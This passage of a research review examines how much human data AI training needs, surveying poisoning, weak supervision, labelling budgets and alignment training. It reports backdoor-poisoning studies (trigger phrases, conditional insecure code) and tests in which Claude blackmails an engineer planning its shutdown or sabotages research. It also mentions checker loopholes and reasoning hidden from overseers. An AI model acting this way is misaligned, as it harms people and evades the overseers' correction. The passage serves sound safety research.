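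The disagreement is partly about measurement. Schreiber and Goldstein count a stopping point as safe if they detect no statistically significant difference from the copy trained on secure code, so they could miss small effects. Betley and colleagues also tracked the probability of misaligned answers, which can reveal a change before the model writes any. Even by Schreiber and Goldstein's measure, stopping training early on the medical data never avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of task performance.

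Early stopping is most useful to a developer who suspects that the examples are flawed. Someone who believes the examples are good has no reason to train a second copy of the model on better ones, and no obvious point at which to stop training.

### How many harmful examples it takes

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compare model sizes most directly in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were harmful. Depending on the dataset, the harmful examples complied with dangerous requests, gave slanted answers about a politician, or contained insecure code that appeared only under certain conditions. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the evidence for this was suggestive but inconclusive for the conditional behaviour. One model family, Gemma-2,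 probably showed the opposite trend.

The slanted answers represent a case with no attacker, in which a company collects an unbalanced set of articles. Something similar might happen with a small group of experts who share a bias.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining instead. They trained models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents to the training data, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's data.

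Larger models needed about as many examples as smaller ones to learn the bad behaviour, which was surprising because people had expected them to need many more. The experiment could have missed a moderate difference, because it tested no numbers between 100 and 250. One model might have needed 110 documents and another 240, a data-efficiency multiplier of more than 2. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, though continued training on clean text did weaken a similar behaviour.

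They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the outcome depended largely on the number of harmful examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This supports the budget argument. If 1% of labels are harmful, a set of 100,000 contains 1,000 harmful labels and a set of 1,000 contains ten, so the smaller set is much safer when the count matters more than the percentage. But the count probably matters more mainly for behaviour that appears only in special circumstances, because ordinary clean examples never contradict it. Correct examples do contradict ordinary wrong answers, and the GPT-4o results suggest that the proportion of wrong answers matters a great deal in that case.

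Random junk in the data is a different case again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict clean text when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their pretraining data is bad. The relative damage roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

and both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size. A higher $C$ means more damage at any given $\varepsilon$. A higher $a$ means that the damage falls faster as developers clean the data. Larger models were therefore not simply more fragile, and a small share of random junk might even hurt them less.

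### Why the two problems have no common scale

When the examples were correct, more capable models mostly needed fewer of them, except for some robot models. When the supervisors were unreliable, greater capability had mixed effects, and on chess a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap.

A more capable student can perform better even if it recovers a smaller share of the gap. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%. One student could reach 80% with correct labels and gets to 70%, so it recovers half the gap. A more capable student could reach 95% and gets to 74%, so it recovers only 40%. The ability that the developer fails to use has grown from 10 percentage points to 21.

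The data-efficiency multiplier doesn't work for the oversight problem either. If labels from the biased tax judge can't take a model beyond 80%, no number of them will get it to 90%, so there is no label count to divide.

Mallen and Belrose came closest to putting weak and good labels on a common scale, since they priced both in dollars. But in their experiments a developer with enough money could always buy reliable supervision, which is impossible in the oversight problem.

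A better experiment would measure how many expert hours increasingly capable students need to reach a fixed level of true accuracy. The researchers would need to know the right answers, while the human judges would find them hard to recognise and could choose how long to spend on each. If the hours fell as students improved, the scarcity argument would hold for that task even with fallible judges. But the hours might rise, or no number of hours might be enough, as Greenblatt's view of hard-to-check work would suggest for sufficiently capable models. No experiment here has varied both the student's capability and the judges' time. Burns and colleagues had students of many sizes but no human judges, while Ye and colleagues had human judges but, in that part of the study, only one size of student and one narrow time limit for each kind of judgement.

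## What AI developers' use of human data shows

AI developers train new models every few months, so they probably know better than anyone how many human examples a task needs. Most keep that information private. In the training recipes that some have published, the number of human demonstrations has stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands since 2022, and models now write and judge most of the other examples. Yet developers are buying more expert work, at least from the supplier whose accounts are best known.

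### Counts in published recipes

To make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that about 40 contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors also ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts. They later preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

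A year later Meta collected twice as many demonstrations, 27,540, for its Llama 2 chatbot. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta stopped there after finding that a smaller, more careful set gave better results than millions of examples from other sources, which it set aside. By then the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, so Meta moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

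| Recipe | Demonstrations | Judgements or graded exercises |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 13,000 | Human rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | About 1.4 million human comparisons |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | About 10,000 by people | About 10,000 examples with human ratings |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | "Thousands" to start, then about 800,000, mostly by models | 66,000 comparisons by a model |
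| Qwen3 (2025) | No count of human ones | 3,995 graded exercises in its reasoning stage |

The units differ from row to row. Each InstructGPT ranking covered four to nine answers, or 6 to 36 pairs, so 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons may therefore be only a modest increase over InstructGPT's total.

Meta also published something close to a learning curve. As new comparisons came in each week, the team trained reward models of several sizes on all the data collected so far. Larger reward models predicted people's preferences better from the same number of comparisons, which fits the experiments on language models. None of the reward models had stopped improving when collection ended, so the 1.4 million comparisons Meta bought don't show how many it needed.

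NVIDIA reports using about 20,000 human-annotated examples to align Nemotron-4 340B, with models generating over 98% of the alignment data. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations after pretraining. A program checked the model's answers to mathematics and coding problems, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples that people had helped edit. The Qwen team reports that training on 3,995 exercises with checkable answers raised its largest model's AIME score from 70.1% to 85.1%.

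These low counts can understate how many people the models learnt from. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages in their pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have learnt some of what OpenAI's contractors taught those models during pretraining. NVIDIA and DeepSeek also used existing chat models to write or judge examples, and those models had themselves needed human data.

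The developers with the strongest models have no stronger model to learn from in this way, and they disclose the least. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish such counts for their leading models. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's data and training method from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. The published numbers therefore come mostly from companies that release their models' weights, and they may understate how much human data it takes to teach a model something no other model can do yet.

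### Spending on expert work

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to produce and grade training material. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 The Information reported on one of Mercor's financial documents, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises that report in Chinese. According to the document, Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models.

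Roughly two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts, or about $410 million in six months. Assuming they earned an average of $100 an hour, that would pay for about 4 million hours of work. Around 2022, training one model on human feedback took thousands of hours. The comparison is loose because Mercor's hours cover several developers and many models, and some are spent testing models rather than training them.

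One supplier's growth can also exaggerate the growth of the market. Reuters reported in 2025 that two of Mercor's older competitors, Surge AI and Scale AI, had taken in over $1 billion and $870 million in 2024, so developers were already spending heavily. It also reported that Google planned to drop Scale after Meta agreed to buy 49% of that company. Work moved from Scale to another supplier would appear as growth at that supplier. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor itself lost Meta's business in 2026 because of a security breach. These changes of supplier don't measure how much data a model needs.

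Investors seem to expect more growth. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* adds that the company wants Chinese developers as customers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that as models become more capable, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". Foody has a commercial interest in this claim, but the revenue so far is consistent with it.

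A forecast from OpenAI seems to be evidence for the opposite. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relays that the company expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data in one year, and less later. But that total could fall even while spending on experts' work rises, because training data can also include licensed books and news archives.

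### How spending can rise while each task needs less

Write $K$ for the number of tasks a developer trains on, $n$ for the human examples each task needs, $h$ for the expert hours in each example and $w$ for the hourly rate. The bill is

$$S = K\,n\,h\,w$$

Better sample efficiency lowers only $n$. With invented numbers, the bill can still grow a lot:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
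| Tasks | 100 | 2,000 |
| Examples per task | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hours per example | 0.5 | 5 |
| Rate per hour | $30 | $90 |
| Total | $1.5 million | $90 million |

The developer pays 60 times as much, even though the newer model needs only a tenth as many examples per task. Each of the other three changes is plausible. Developers now want models to do legal analysis, medicine and long software projects as well as hold a conversation, and examples of such work take longer to write or judge. Comparing pieces of professional work like those in GDPval takes over an hour, and at that rate Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have taken about 700 people a full year. Lawyers also charge more than people who judge which of two chatbot replies is more polite.

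There is also an economic reason. When an hour of an expert's time improves a model more than it used to, it is worth more to the developer, who may well buy more hours.

The kind of work that experts sell is also changing. In a *reinforcement learning environment*, a model practises in a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, and a checker scores the result. The expert designs the exercise and decides what counts as success, and the model can then attempt it as often as the developer likes. Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on one exercise and the model attempts it 1,000 times. That is 36 seconds of the accountant's time per scored attempt, plus any time spent fixing loopholes that the model finds in the checker.

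Dina reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, an AI-training startup, in July 2026. According to 茄子, Deeptune designs environments of this kind, and some researchers think they could replace human feedback for certain purposes. In September 2025, TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders were discussing spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. A count of demonstrations doesn't include the work that goes into these environments. A developer that replaced 10,000 demonstrations with 4,000 exercises would appear to need no demonstrations, even though its experts might be working longer hours than before.

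So neither the small counts in the recipes nor the rising bills show how $n$ has changed for a fixed task. The spending is relevant to one step of the optimistic argument, the claim that the expert time developers can afford won't shrink as fast as the need per task. So far that time seems to be growing, but this doesn't necessarily leave more time for each judgement. If a developer has twenty times the hours and twenty times the tasks, it can spend longer on each judgement only if $n$ has fallen.

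### Advice that changed a model's own conduct

All these counts depend on being able to tell when a model has learnt the task. This is much harder to tell for good behaviour than for arithmetic, because a developer wants good behaviour to hold in situations outside the training data.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, Claude works as an agent with a strongly stated goal and gets a chance to achieve it unethically. For example, it might find out that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

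The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The researchers also tried a less direct one, training it on conversations in which a *person* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI has no tools in these conversations and nothing of its own at stake.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned actions on the tests |
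|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

About 10,000 demonstrations of the right action barely helped, even though their situations were very similar to the test. Demonstrations that also gave the reasons for the same choice helped much more. The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used one twenty-eighth as much text.

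That factor of 28 is a data-efficiency multiplier between two datasets, with the model held fixed. It is much larger than the factor of 2 to 5 between the robot models π0 and π0.5. A developer that improved its examples and its model at the same time could easily credit the model with a saving that came from the examples. (The small curated datasets in earlier experiments raise the same difficulty.)

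Kutasov and colleagues then audited the models automatically for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests had not reduced misbehaviour in this audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

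On the original tests, 85 million tokens of dilemmas and 3 million tokens of advice look equally effective. On the audit, no amount of dilemmas the researchers tried produced the improvement that the advice did, so there is no multiplier to calculate. A learning curve based only on the original tests would not have shown this difference. The researchers also warn that training on cases like the test makes the test worse at detecting misalignment while leaving most of the misalignment in place.

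Claude drafted the scenarios and answers for all of these examples, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The rewriting mattered most, since without it the model misbehaved in 19% of cases, hardly better than with no training. Humans contributed no demonstrations, only the constitution, the instructions for the pipeline, and the researchers' judgement about which of many trial datasets to keep.

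This resembles the hope that a capable model needs only a clear statement of what people want, because it can work out the examples itself. It also required a model that could already recognise when it had written a good answer. The researchers got worse results when they selected training examples with Anthropic's reward model for human preferences than when they used a simple instruction to filter out misbehaviour. They think the reward model was poor at judging how an agent should act in such situations.

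The study doesn't show that better models need less of this training. Most of the experiments used two types of Claude model, both small or mid-sized, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also acknowledge that their automated audits may miss harmful behaviour.

### When training doesn't carry over

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which involved blackmail. In one experiment, training on both the documents and the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

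OpenAI had tried a related method two months earlier, with much weaker results. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) about AIs that choose the right action. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions.

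On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy given documents about bad AIs mostly behaved like the one given documents about good AIs, and it did better on one test. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three copies had about the same average score.

The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because one of Anthropic's experiments cut misbehaviour significantly with 14 million tokens of stories. Anthropic's documents described the character its own model was supposed to adopt, whereas OpenAI's described other, fictional AIs. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and safety training might have strengthened that effect. Nobody has yet varied these differences one at a time.

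*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside Claude's network, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey sees many training runs but gives no count of examples or success rate. The judgement is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which also found that the obvious training failed to carry over. But it suggests that the advice data was an unusually good case, since Lindsey still described generalization as often poor seven months after Anthropic had published the method.

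Work on emergent misalignment found that narrow training on harmful examples can have broad effects, so training on a small dataset doesn't always generalize poorly. Developers can't yet reliably predict which training will generalize. Lindsey's team is studying this partly for that reason and partly because checking models is getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves overseers less to read.

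Whether a lesson carries over to new situations can matter more than sample efficiency. Suppose honesty has to hold in 200 kinds of situation, and a model needs 500 examples to learn it in one of them. If the lesson carries over to all the others, those 500 examples are enough, but if it carries over to none, the developer needs 100,000. In that case, a model with ten times the sample efficiency would still need 10,000, and the developer would have to think of all 200 situations in advance.
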